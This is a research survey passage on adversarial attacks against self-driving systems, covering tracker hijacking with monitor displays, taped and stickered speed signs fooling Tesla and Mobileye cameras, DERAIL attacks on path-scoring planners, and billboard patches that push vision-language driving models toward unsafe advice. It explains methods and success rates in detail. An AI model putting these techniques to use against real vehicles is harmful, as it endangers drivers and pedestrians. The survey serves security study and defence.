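The route rule stopped the patch from working on TCP. Wong and colleagues think the PID controller probably did the same for NEAT. But that controller passed on a constant wrong angle, so it does not block every error. The patch had only weakened NEAT's right turn, and a stronger or longer-lasting change might have reached the wheels.

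The researchers calculate that the route rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The rule works because the patch cannot change the car's satellite positioning. It is not designed as a defence, and earlier research found that such rules can cause mistakes in normal driving. The attacker in this study did not know about the rule. An attacker who did could try to keep the false path just inside the limit, but this would make the deviation in each frame smaller.

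Stopping may have been easier to cause because the rule compares directions and does not check whether the car has a good reason to slow down. The feedback loop also helps the attacker, because a car stopped in front of a patch keeps recording the same picture, while a car that starts to turn sees the patch from a new angle and may recover.

The study covers two places in one simulated town and three agents that use cameras but not LiDAR. The attacker has white-box access to the network. Wong and colleagues show individual drives, so their results don't give a success rate. They also report no steering attack on Rails, which has neither satellite input nor waypoints for a controller to follow. Such an attack would have been the best test of whether steering attacks succeed without those safeguards.

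### Attacking the tracker itself

A tracker protects the car from brief errors by relying on its own predictions when a detection is missing. An attacker who corrupts those predictions can make an error last longer. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* proposed this kind of attack, called tracker hijacking, in 2020. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) developed a version for physical displays.

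The attack first makes the detector draw the box slightly to one side of the real object, close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track. The tracker then estimates that the object is moving sideways. The attack then hides the object for a few frames, and the track continues in the false direction. By the time the detector finds the object again, the track is too far from the object to match it.

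This takes little. In a hypothetical example, a car 1.8 metres wide is standing still, and the tracker matches two boxes if their overlap is at least 30% of their combined area.

1. In frame 1, the false box is 0.9 metres too far right. The overlap is 0.9/2.7 = 33%, so it matches.
2. The camera records 20 frames per second, so the car seems to have moved at 0.9/0.05 = 18 metres per second. A cautious filter accepts half of the shift and a fifth of the speed. The track is now 0.45 metres to the right and moving right at 3.6 metres per second.
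3. In frames 2 to 4, the detector finds nothing, and the tracker moves the track at its estimated speed.
4. In frame 5, the detector finds the real car again. The track is 0.45 + 4 × 0.05 × 3.6 = 1.17 metres to the right, and the overlap is 0.63/2.97 = 21%, so there is no match.

The tracker can keep the false track until R frames pass without a match, and it gives the real car a new track only after H consecutive detections. The attack fools the detector for four frames, but the resulting error continues after the detector recovers.

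Ma and colleagues use this in two attacks. In a "move-in" attack, a car parked at the roadside seems to enter the lane, so the victim brakes. In a "move-out" attack, a car in the lane seems to move aside, so the victim keeps driving towards it.

The false box must be as far away as possible while still matching the old track, and the true box must disappear at the same time. These aims conflict during optimisation. The 2020 attack added the two losses together, and at some weightings the box vanished, while at others it hardly moved. ControlLoc optimises one loss at a time. It first makes the false box the only one around the object, then adjusts the box's position and shape. If the true box returns, ControlLoc goes back to the first step. It also searches for the most sensitive area on the back of the vehicle before computing the patch.

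The attack succeeded in 98.1% of tests on recorded driving scenes, across four detectors and four trackers, and needed 2.8 frames on average. An attack counted as successful if, when it ended, the tracker could no longer match the real object to any existing track. This test is stricter than checking for a missing detection box, but it does not include the planner.

For the physical test, the researchers mounted a 32-inch monitor on the back of a car and played an advertisement with four altered frames, one to shift the bounding box and three to hide it. They filmed the monitor from an approaching vehicle in 72 combinations of position, light and background, with five videos of each, and ran Apollo's detector and tracker on the recordings. The attack succeeded in 79% of the videos. The success rate was 87% under cloudy skies, but fell to 77% in sun, which dimmed the display, and 73% at night,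 when the display caused glare.

Ma and colleagues' reconstruction of the 2020 method succeeded in none of these videos. They worked from the appendix of the original paper, which had tested the idea mainly by setting the box positions by hand, so a better implementation might have done better.

The researchers measured the effect on driving by running Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. They moved the track directly, using the speeds, durations and distances from the road recordings, so they did not have to show the monitor to a simulated camera. The paper's abstract reports collisions in 72.5% of runs and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3%, but the detailed results give 72.1% and 82.9%. There were no collisions or unnecessary emergency stops without the attack.

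Move-out attacks often failed at 10 km/h because the false track expired before the car reached the obstacle. Move-in attacks became less reliable at high speed because the car could pass the parked vehicle before the false track moved far enough into its path. A longer memory therefore protects a car against missing boxes but lets a hijacked track mislead the car for longer. Ma and colleagues did not test production cars, but they note that Tesla's software also keeps hidden objects in memory for a short time.

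Another sensor can cancel a camera error. When Apollo combined camera and LiDAR data with the camera as the main sensor, the attack still succeeded in 76.8% of runs. When LiDAR was the main sensor, it often corrected the false position, because the monitor changed how the car looked to the camera but not the distance or shape that LiDAR measured.

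## Tests on real and commercial cars

Apollo and OpenPilot are open platforms, so researchers can read the code, change a tracker setting and rerun a test. Most cars on sale have closed driver-assistance software, and an outsider can usually observe only the dashboard display, the messages on the car's internal network and the car's movement. Tests on these cars reveal less about why an attack succeeds or fails, but they include the real camera and software and any safeguards the maker has added.

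### Speed-limit signs on a test track

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on the sign recognition of an unnamed production car. The researchers worked at Harman International, a car-electronics supplier, and believed this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier. They had no access to the car's model or its confidence scores, so they computed perturbations on their own classifiers and relied on these to fool the car's as well. They chose speed-limit signs because most commercial systems at the time recognised no others. They kept the perturbations to shades of grey, which can pass for wear or sun damage.

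The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer, which would have meant printing a great many. To narrow the choice, they displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at different angles, and ran a different classifier on the photographs. Each candidate's score was

score = N(clean sign read correctly, altered sign misread) / N(clean sign read correctly)

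where N counts camera positions. About 100 candidates scored above 0.9, and the researchers chose by hand which of those to print. They could not use the car itself for this step because its sign recognition worked only while it was moving.

They then drove the car around a track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h and read the recognised speed limits from its internal network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and did so on almost every lap. The printed signs had already passed two rounds of selection, so a newly computed sign would be much less likely to fool it.

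Some signs made the system report the speed limit the attackers had chosen. Others froze it for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as a success but could not explain. They counted a sign as a failure if the system did not react to it, although that result would suit an attacker who wanted to hide a speed limit. A person drove throughout, and the paper does not report any effect on the car's motion or any reply from its maker.

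### Tesla's wipers and lane following

In the same year, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, published attacks that did change a car's behavior. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes the lab's tests on a Model S with software from 2018. The researchers had broken into the car's Autopilot computer, which let them feed it images and read the networks' outputs, but the physical attacks they developed do not require breaking into the victim's car.

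The researchers first targeted the automatic wipers. A network takes the image from a wide-angle camera behind the windscreen and outputs a rain score between 0 and 1. Although the researchers had access to the computer, they had to treat the network as a black box because some of its layers were proprietary and it used 8-bit integer arithmetic. Each trial took at least a second, which ruled out methods that need very many queries.

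They used particle swarm optimisation instead, starting with 50 random noise patterns and testing each one. They then repeatedly moved each pattern towards a mix of its own best version so far and the best version of any pattern. This raised the rain score of one dry picture from 0.0113 to 0.8204 with a change that people could hardly see, and the wipers started.

For the physical version, the researchers put a screen in front of the car and used the car's own rain score to optimise the displayed image. Black and white speckles had little effect, probably because the camera could not resolve them. A coarser texture resembling water or stone switched on the wipers.

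Lane following was harder to disable. Patches around a painted line made the line disappear from the car's display, but even the smallest patches that worked were conspicuous enough that a driver would probably notice them. The researchers concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust, and suspected that its training data included many broken or partly covered lines.

A network that can fill in a broken lane line may also detect a line that does not exist. The researchers stuck three small markers on the ground at an intersection, and the car, with Autosteer on, treated them as a continuation of its right-hand lane line. It followed them diagonally across the intersection. On the far side, it treated the real left-hand line as its right-hand line and entered the lane for oncoming traffic.

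The fake-lane attack targeted the control of a commercial car, but the report describes only one staged scene and does not give the number of attempts or the car's speed. Morgulis and colleagues, writing shortly afterwards, did not think the attack had been demonstrated in real driving conditions.

Tesla dismissed both attacks in replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings. The company said that drivers would not encounter a television directly in front of the windscreen, that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta, and that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. Overriding Autopilot only helps if the driver notices the error soon enough, which the lane test did not measure.

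The Register (2019) reported that Tesla had "seemingly patched the security bugs" and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, had praised the work. The fixes Tesla described, from 2017 and 2018, closed the software vulnerability that had let the researchers take over the steering remotely. In its replies about the wipers and lanes, Tesla mentioned no change to either.

### A strip of tape on a speed-limit sign

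In February 2020, the security company McAfee published a test in which an altered sign made a car accelerate. Its researchers had designed stickers that fooled their own sign classifier, and they put these on a 35 mph sign in front of two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. The cars' Mobileye cameras read the sign as 85 mph.

The researchers then removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working. One strip of black tape, about 2 inches (5 cm) long, still made the camera read 85 when it extended the middle of the 3. The commercial camera was therefore easier to fool than the laboratory classifier. This attack only changes the shape of a digit and needs no gradient or optimisation. According to McAfee, many people who saw the sign did not notice the change.

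The wrong speed limit on the dashboard could affect the car's speed only because some Teslas let the driver set the cruise control to the recognised limit by tapping a lever twice. When the McAfee researchers did this, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and they braked well before it got there. The test covered every step from the altered object to the car's motion, unlike the OpenPilot test on a real Camry, in which researchers injected recorded lane detections. But it worked only with the first version of the cruise-control feature, and only after the driver had accepted the new speed.

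McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in autumn 2019. Both thanked the researchers but announced no plans to change the existing system. Mobileye said its newer cameras handled such cases, and McAfee could not reproduce the error on a 2020 car with the newest Mobileye camera, although it tested that car only briefly. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. McAfee noted that the newest Teslas did not seem to recognise speed-limit signs at all. The tape therefore exposed a fault in one generation of one product, but many cars with that camera were still on the road.

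### Success that does not carry over

Tests on one or two models cannot show how common such weaknesses are. At the NDSS security conference in 2025, researchers from the University of California, Irvine, and elsewhere presented what the university describes as the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer car brands (UC Irvine, 2025). The lead author, Ningfei Wang, also led the 2023 study in which five stop-sign attacks caused no violations.

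The team tested three representative attack designs from academic research on stop signs and speed limit signs, using stickers with swirling, multicoloured patterns. Some were meant to hide a real sign, and others to make the car recognise a sign that was not there. Wang said that anyone with a colour printer, a computer with a graphics card and freely available software could make them.

Some attacks succeeded 100% of the time against a particular function of a commercial system, but this success did not generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than earlier research had suggested. Similarly, McAfee's tape worked on one generation of camera but failed on a later one.

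The university's announcement lists ignored signs, emergency braking and speeding as possible consequences. The tests measured what the cars recognised, and a car that displays a false stop sign does not necessarily brake for it. The announcement mentions Waymo's driverless taxis only to illustrate how widespread automated driving has become.

The low rates may be partly because pixel-by-pixel perturbations transfer poorly, a problem Ma and colleagues tried to overcome with DiffSign's logo-like images. Another possible cause, identified in the NDSS study, is that many cars keep detected signs in memory.

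### Sign memory

Commercial sign recognition often includes what Wang and his co-authors call spatial memorisation. Once the system detects a sign, it keeps the sign registered until it has served its purpose, even if the camera no longer detects it. A stop sign, for example, would stay registered until the car reaches the place where it should stop. The researchers inferred this design from how the cars behaved, since the software is closed.

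The trackers described earlier delete a track after a fixed number of missed frames, but sign memory keeps a sign however many frames the detector misses. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to keep the car from registering it at any point in the approach, while a fake sign has to register only once. Wang said that memory makes hiding a sign harder but makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

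The NDSS study built new success metrics around this design. A simplified version shows how they differ from a share of fooled frames. Let qᵢ be the probability that the system detects the sign, real or fake, in frame i of an approach with n frames. If one detection is enough to register a sign and the frames are independent,

chance of hiding a real sign = (1 − q₁) · (1 − q₂) · … · (1 − qₙ)

chance of inventing a sign = 1 − (1 − q₁) · (1 − q₂) · … · (1 − qₙ)

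The percentage of frames in which an attack works can be a poor measure of whether the attack succeeds overall. If a sticker has a 95% chance of hiding a real sign in each frame, and frames are independent, the chance that it hides the sign in all of 60 frames is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If another sticker has only a 5% chance per frame of making the system detect a fake sign, the chance that the system detects it at least once in 60 frames is about 95%.

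The result depends heavily on how many detections a system needs before it registers a sign. The following calculation compares two possible rules, again for 60 independent frames:

| Frames in which the system detects the sign | Chance of registration if one detection is enough | Chance if it needs three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | almost 0 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.7% |
| 20% | almost 100% | 32% |
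| 50% | almost 100% | 99% |

Under the stricter rule, the sticker that hides a sign in 95% of frames nearly always succeeds, while the one that makes a false sign appear in 5% of frames nearly always fails. Memory is therefore most useful for faking a sign when the system registers signs quickly. In practice, detections also come in streaks, which makes three in a row more likely than the table indicates. Manufacturers don't usually publish their rules, so an outsider can't convert a frame-by-frame score into a success rate for a particular car.

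The researchers applied the new metrics to existing attacks and made seven observations, some of which contradict claims in earlier papers. An attack with a better average over all frames may be less effective if it leaves a few frames in which the car can register the sign.

DiffSign creates fake signs, so its high success rate on two commercial systems fits this account. That result does not prove that memory was the cause, since the images also transferred well across seven recognition models outside the cars.

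Changing a speed limit, as in the McAfee test, falls between hiding a real object and inventing a false one. The system must register the wrong number and not replace it with the correct one. How often an attack achieves this would depend on whether the system keeps its first reading or its latest, which the McAfee test did not examine.

### What a simulator leaves out

The commercial tests help to judge how far collisions in the CARLA and LGSVL simulators apply to real roads. Lighting is the most obvious difference between simulation and the road. Wong and colleagues had to switch off lighting on their patches in CARLA. Tencent Keen Security Lab praised Tesla's lane recognition only in ordinary conditions, without strong light, rain, snow or dust. Morgulis and colleagues drove their laps over several hours of changing daylight, but in one desert location.

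The camera's processing also changes a perturbation before it reaches the network. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, the Tesla's cameras recorded a high-dynamic-range image, and software compressed its brightness range to suit the network, a step called tone mapping. For example, a hypothetical tone curve might replace each brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, with its square root. Raising a dark area from 0.04 to 0.06 would then change the output by 0.045, while raising a bright area from 0.81 to 0.83 would change it by only 0.011, so the same ink contrast would be about four times weaker in the bright area. An attacker who computes a patch on finished simulator images doesn't account for tone mapping unless the simulator reproduces the target's camera software.

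The lens also matters, because the wide-angle camera in the wiper test distorted the scene so much that the screen in front of the car took up only a small part of the picture.

Unknown software in a car can make an attack weaker or stronger than a simulation predicts. Sign memory defeats many hiding attacks that would otherwise succeed, but it can also make a false sign persist after a single misread frame. A simulation of a sign classifier would not have predicted the one-minute freeze in the Harman test. McAfee's researchers learned from an owners' forum and Tesla's release notes that a recognised speed limit could set the cruise control. A test without that feature would have recorded the tape's effect as only a display error.

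In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020), Mobileye said that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone and would also use crowd-sourced maps. Software could use a map that stores the limit as 35 mph to overrule a camera reading of 85 mph. But Mobileye was describing future vehicles, and the 2016 Teslas in the test accelerated.

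The second source also has to be independent of the first. The Model S that Tencent's researchers tested had radar and ultrasonic sensors, and its software maintained a map of its surroundings. But the software built the map's lanes from what the cameras detected, so the false lane entered the map too, and radar cannot check a painted line. The researchers concluded that the car chose its path from camera-based lane recognition alone, and recommended enabling it to recognise lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

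Researchers have begun to move closed-loop tests onto hardware. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for hardware testing, citing the 2023 stop-sign study that Wang led. *MetAdv* (2025), a test platform, sends control commands from a simulation to physical vehicles. This adds real vehicle motion to the loop, but the rendered images still leave out the effects of printing and of the camera lens.

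*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes JackZebra, an attack in which a vehicle drives ahead of the victim and displays a series of precomputed patches to lead it to another destination. The attacking vehicle estimates the victim's position and adjusts its own, and both are meant to obey traffic lights and stop signs on the way. The attack worked in the CARLA simulator and on a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car. The DonkeyCar test involved a real camera and real motion, but the car lacks the sign memory, maps and proprietary software of a commercial vehicle.

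### Attacks outside research

Researchers staged every attack described above, and none of these accounts describes malicious use of an adversarial example against a car in traffic. In its 2019 reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the report. It did not say how it would recognise such a case. A car that misreads a sign because of tape may leave the same record as one that misreads a dirty sign, and the tape may be gone before anyone inspects the sign.

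McAfee wrote that an attacker could feasibly cause harm in this way but called its work "highly academic at this time". Steve Povolny, who led the research group, told Dark Reading that his team was not claiming attackers were likely to drive cars off the road (*Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*). These assessments date from 2019 and 2020, when fewer cars acted on what their cameras recognised.

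## Attacks on learned planners and vision-language driving models

In most of the production cars described above, a network recognised signs or lane lines, and other software decided how to respond. Newer driving models leave more of the decision to the network. Some score many candidate paths, and the car follows the one with the highest score. Others use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to describe the scene and recommend an action in words. Researchers have attacked both kinds, but few tests let the attacked model's decisions change what the camera saw next.

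### Choosing among ready-made paths

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that choose a path from a list. In these planners, a vision network turns the camera images into features arranged as a bird's-eye view of the road, and a scoring head uses these features to score each candidate path. DiffusionDrive has 20 candidates, which it refines in two short steps. The other three planners are versions of GTRS that choose from 4,096 paths (GTRS-DP), 8,192 (GTRS-Aug) and 16,384 (GTRS-Dense).

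GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also score each path for safety, such as collision risk, but they predict this risk from the same camera features. None of the four checks the chosen path against a fixed geometric rule, whereas two of the older CARLA agents overrode paths that pointed too far from the route.

A path that is safe on one road may be dangerous on another, so the list always contains unsafe candidates. The attacker only has to make one of them score highest. Suppose path A stays in the lane and scores 2.0, while path B drifts 3 metres to the left and scores 1.6. If a perturbation lowers A's score by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.1, the planner still picks A. If it changes each score by 0.25, the planner picks B.

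As with the game-playing DQN agents, always taking the option with the highest score leaves the attacker no useful gradient. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replace the winning path with a weighted average of all the candidates:

average path = Σ pᵥ·τᵥ, with pᵥ = e^(β·ℓᵥ) / Σⱼ e^(β·ℓⱼ)

Here τᵥ is a candidate path, ℓᵥ is its score, and β sets how strongly the average favours high scores. With β = 1, path B has a weight of 0.40 in the example, and the average path ends 1.20 metres to the left. After the smaller change in scores, it ends 1.35 metres to the left. The planner still picks A, but the attacker can tell from the shift in the average path that the perturbation is working.

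The attack, called DERAIL, maximises a weighted sum of three properties of this average path: driving far forward with little sideways movement, moving far to the side, and braking abruptly. It doesn't use the positions of other vehicles or road edges. The three aims partly conflict. Removing the braking term raised the collision rate for three of the four planners, for example from 48.7% to 57.0% for GTRS-Dense.

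Bouzidi and colleagues tested an attack on perception that made the features as different as possible from those of the clean image. It barely changed DiffusionDrive's driving score, which went from 0.91 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. A large change in the features may raise or lower the scores of all candidate paths together, so that the planner still chooses the same one. With the same limit on pixel changes, an attack that maximised the planner's training loss lowered the driving score to 0.60, and DERAIL lowered it to 0.37.

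The researchers also offer a theoretical argument based on the margin m between the scores of the safe and the unsafe path. If a change of size ‖ΔZ‖ in the features can move any score by at most L·‖ΔZ‖, the unsafe path can win only if

‖ΔZ‖ > m / (2L)

The paper presents a change of this size as enough to cause a switch, but its proof shows only that a smaller change cannot cause one. A larger change may still fail if it moves both scores the same way. Therefore, only the experiments support the claim that these planners are easy to fool.

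### What NAVSIM moves and what it holds fixed

Bouzidi and colleagues ran all their experiments on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real drives. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes it as "non-reactive" in its full title. According to *BLUE* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a different driving model, the planner receives the sensor data from one moment and returns a path for the next 4 seconds. A controller and a bicycle model then drive a simulated car along that path in steps of a tenth of a second, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner receives no new sensor data during those 4 seconds.

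In the loop equations given earlier, the camera R and the policy π run once, and the vehicle model F runs 40 times. The test therefore measures the car's simulated motion, which a comparison of predicted waypoints does not. Bouzidi and colleagues describe the evaluation as closed-loop, but it is closed-loop only for the controller and the simulated car, and open-loop for the attacked network.

This probably makes the attacks look stronger than they would be on a car that keeps updating its plan. A planner that ran ten times a second would produce 40 paths in 4 seconds, and the attacker would have to shift many of them in the same direction. DERAIL takes 1 to 2 seconds to compute a pixel perturbation for one scene.

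NAVSIM combines several measures into one driving score:

score = NC × DAC × (weighted sum of progress, time to collision, comfort and driving direction)

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision, DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area, and each is 1 otherwise. If either is 0, the score for that scene is 0. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if both kept their current speed and direction, so a path can be unsafe by this measure without ending in a crash.

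Such planners can be tested in closed loop. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) takes planners trained only on NAVSIM and runs them in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes in 3D. HUGSIM updates the car's position at every step, and the surrounding vehicles react to the car. Running DERAIL in HUGSIM would show whether the planners recover.

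### Altered pixels and pasted patches

In the digital attack, Bouzidi and colleagues changed each pixel of the front camera's image by up to 8 levels out of 255 and computed a new perturbation for every scene. Each cell in the table gives the result without the attack, then with it.

| Planner | Driving score | Caused a collision | Left the drivable area | Unsafe time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
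| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 → 0.37 | 1.0% → 38.4% | 2.0% → 32.0% | 4.3% → 52.7% |
| GTRS-DP | 0.78 → 0.16 | 11.3% → 50.7% | 3.5% → 60.4% | 12.1% → 58.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.83 → 0.22 | 9.5% → 45.0% | 0.4% → 47.9% | 10.0% → 51.4% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.83 → 0.50 | 7.9% → 25.8% | 1.0% → 10.5% | 8.2% → 27.5% |

The paper reports a 100% success rate on all four planners, but it counts any drop in the driving score as a success. Its conclusion also gives collision rates of up to 60.4%, but in the detailed results that figure is the share of scenes in which GTRS-DP left the drivable area.

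In a version closer to a physical attack, the researchers digitally added a patch to the nearest vehicle 5 to 10 metres ahead in the recorded images, but they didn't print one. The patch covered half the vehicle's width and half its height. They computed one patch for each recorded drive, used it in every suitable scene of that drive, and measured its effect on those same scenes, so the results don't show how well it would work on another road.

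| Planner | Driving score | Caused a collision | Unsafe time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 → 0.79 | 1.3% → 13.6% | 4.9% → 22.8% |
| GTRS-DP | 0.80 → 0.78 | 9.3% → 10.7% | 9.5% → 10.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.93 → 0.86 | 2.6% → 9.1% | 2.7% → 8.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.7% → 2.9% | 0.8% → 2.6% |

The computed patch raised DiffusionDrive's rate of unsafe time to collision to 22.8%. A patch of random colours raised it only to 7.1%, so most of the rise came from the computed pattern. GTRS-Dense lost just 3.3% of its score on average, but it lost 26.2% on one drive that the paper presents separately, and its collision rate there rose from 8.3% to 33.3%. All the rates for that drive are multiples of 8.33%, as they would be with 12 scenes, so three extra collisions could account for the whole rise.

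Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the patches' weaker effect to the need for one pattern to work in many scenes, but that is probably only part of the reason. They also tested a perturbation that altered pixels across the whole front image and stayed the same in every frame. On a smaller selection of drives, it cut DiffusionDrive's score by 41.9%, compared with 57.8% for perturbations computed frame by frame. The patches cut the score by 13.4%, so their limited size and position seem to matter more than the use of a fixed pattern.

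### Drivers that put the scene into words

Vision-language driving models give their reasons in sentences, unlike planners that produce numerical scores people rarely see. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three such models in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*. Dolphins describes the road in free text. OmniDrive adds 3D coordinates to its answers. LeapVAD first lists critical objects, such as pedestrians, and then decides what to do using either a fast process or a slower, more deliberate one.

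The researchers built two scenes in CARLA. In the first, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses, and the patch fills an advertising panel on a bus shelter. In the second, the car drives at 85 km/h on a highway with a concrete barrier on its right, and the patch is on a billboard. The patch never covers the pedestrian or the barrier.

The attack is black-box. In each of 150 rounds, it generates 20 random noise patterns, tests the current patch with each pattern added and then subtracted, and moves the patch towards the changes that worked best. The paper reports a total of about 6,000 queries, but the attack also tests each candidate under five random shifts in position, brightness and contrast, which would make 30,000.

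The models answer in different formats, so the attack scores the meaning of the answer:

loss = 1 − cos(e_answer, e_target)

Here e_answer and e_target are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the model's answer and of the attacker's target sentence. CLIP, the image-and-text model that DiffSign also used, produces both. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. For the crosswalk, the target sentence is an instruction to accelerate because the road is clear. The cosine is another surrogate objective, and an answer can resemble the target in wording without recommending the same action. The researchers therefore measured success separately, as the share of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action.

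| Model | No attack, both scenes | Crosswalk | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% |

The paper does not report a test with an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern, so it is unclear how much of the effect any large, colourful panel would have produced.

The patches also changed the descriptions. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without the attack and in 21.2% with it. For LeapVAD, the rate fell from 94.6% to 48.2%, but it recommended accelerating in 68.4% of the attacked frames. If both figures cover the same frames, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended accelerating in at least 16.6% of them (68.4 + 48.2 − 100). On the highway, the same calculation gives at least 27% of frames for Dolphins and 34% for the other two models. A correct description is therefore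 weak evidence that the model will choose a safe action.

Fernandez and colleagues call these experiments closed-loop, but they scored the models' advice frame by frame. They did not report collisions, lane departures or any other measure of how the car moved.

The researchers argue that filtering over several frames would not help, because the unsafe advice lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, sampled half a second apart. The highest figure is hard to reconcile with the set-up, because the billboard becomes visible at about 80 metres and a car at 85 km/h covers that distance in 3.4 seconds, enough time for only seven frames. The errors lasted much longer than one frame, but their exact duration is uncertain.

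### From one vision-language driver to another

An attacker who rents a billboard cannot know which model an approaching car uses. Four of the same researchers examined this problem in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025). They computed one patch for each model in the same two scenes, then tested every patch on every model. The table gives the success rates at the crosswalk.

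| Patch computed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

On the highway, the transferred patches succeeded in 61.7% to 74.3% of cases. A single patch optimised for all three models succeeded in 63.5% to 69.8%, so not knowing the model would not lower an attacker's success rate by much.

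The researchers calculate a patch's transfer rate by dividing its success rate on the new model by its success rate on the model it was computed for. The Dolphins patch, for instance, has a transfer rate of 58.3/76.0 = 0.77 on OmniDrive. They report an average of 0.815 at the crosswalk. They conclude that OmniDrive is partly protected from patches made for the other two models because it has a different vision encoder, the part that turns the image into features.

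One ratio, for the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, doesn't follow this rule. The formula gives 72.1/71.7 = 1.01, but the paper reports 0.85, which comes from dividing by OmniDrive's own 84.4%. The highway results contain the same discrepancy. Applying the formula throughout raises the crosswalk average to 0.84. It also raises the average for patches transferred to OmniDrive from 0.81 to 0.89, which makes OmniDrive the most exposed of the three models instead of the least. The corrected ratios still support the main finding that the patches transfer well, but they no longer support the claim that a different encoder protects OmniDrive.

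These rates are also open-loop results, from recorded CARLA runs with five trials for each combination. Even in the same crosswalk scene, the success rate of direct attacks on OmniDrive is 71.8% in one study and 84.4% in the other, a gap about as large as many of the differences between direct and transferred patches.

Transfer was much weaker between the planners that score candidate paths. Bouzidi and colleagues found almost none between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS family, and only a little within that family, whose members share a vision network. One likely reason is that their perturbations changed each pixel only slightly, and such fine detail can be lost because DiffusionDrive and GTRS shrink the camera image to different sizes. A patch with unrestricted colours survives resizing better. The two groups also measured different things, changes in written advice and changes in a planned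 path, and the first can happen without the second.

### A closed-loop test of a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs the action itself instead of only giving advice. VLAs also control robot arms. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) attacked SimLingo, a VLA that drives in CARLA, and TransFuser, the camera-and-LiDAR network described earlier, which the paper classes as modular.

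The Adversarial Flow Matching (AFM) attack converts the camera image into a compact code, changes the code slightly, and uses an image generator to turn the result back into a picture, instead of adding noise directly to the pixels. The changes look like natural variations. AFM chooses them to make the features inside the driving model as different as possible from the normal ones, with extra weight on the lower part of the picture, where the road is. It therefore distorts perception without aiming for any particular driving path.

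In the open-loop test, an attack counted as successful if the predicted path led to a collision, left the road or deviated too far from the lane. AFM succeeded against SimLingo on 87.1% of daytime images and 86.0% of night-time images. Against TransFuser, it succeeded on 88.2% of images from ordinary highway driving and 69.4% of images from busy junctions. The older PGD method succeeded more often in all four settings but damaged the image much more visibly.

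Zeng and colleagues then ran a truly closed-loop test, in which SimLingo drove ten routes from Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA test routes, while they altered every tenth frame. Without an attack, SimLingo completed every route with no infractions. The table compares the open-loop results for daytime images with the closed-loop results for the six attacks tested. Collision counts are averages over the ten routes.

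| Attack | Open loop: success rate | Closed loop: route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions | Routes on which the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95.5% | 23.1% | 16.3% | 2.4 | 70% |
| AFM | 87.1% | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 79.5% | 42.3% | 15.0% | 2.7 | 70% |
| PerC-AL | 71.4% | 10.6% | 26.1% | 1.4 | 50% |
| DiffAttack | 60.0% | 5.1% | 18.6% | 0.6 | 70% |
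| NCF | 32.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

The open-loop ranking is almost the reverse of the ranking by route completion. NCF, which only changes colours, had the lowest success rate on still images, yet the car completed no part of any route under it. This is probably because the open-loop test counts a stationary path as safe, since it hits nothing and leaves no lane. In closed loop, a car that follows such a path may never start again, as with the stopping patches on the older CARLA agents.

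Route completion alone would also be misleading. The fast gradient sign method let the car travel furthest but caused the most collisions, perhaps because a moving car has more chances to hit something. Zeng and colleagues regard stopping as the less serious outcome and stress AFM's high off-road rate. But a stopped car can still be dangerous, depending on where it stops, and AFM left the car stuck on 60% of the routes.

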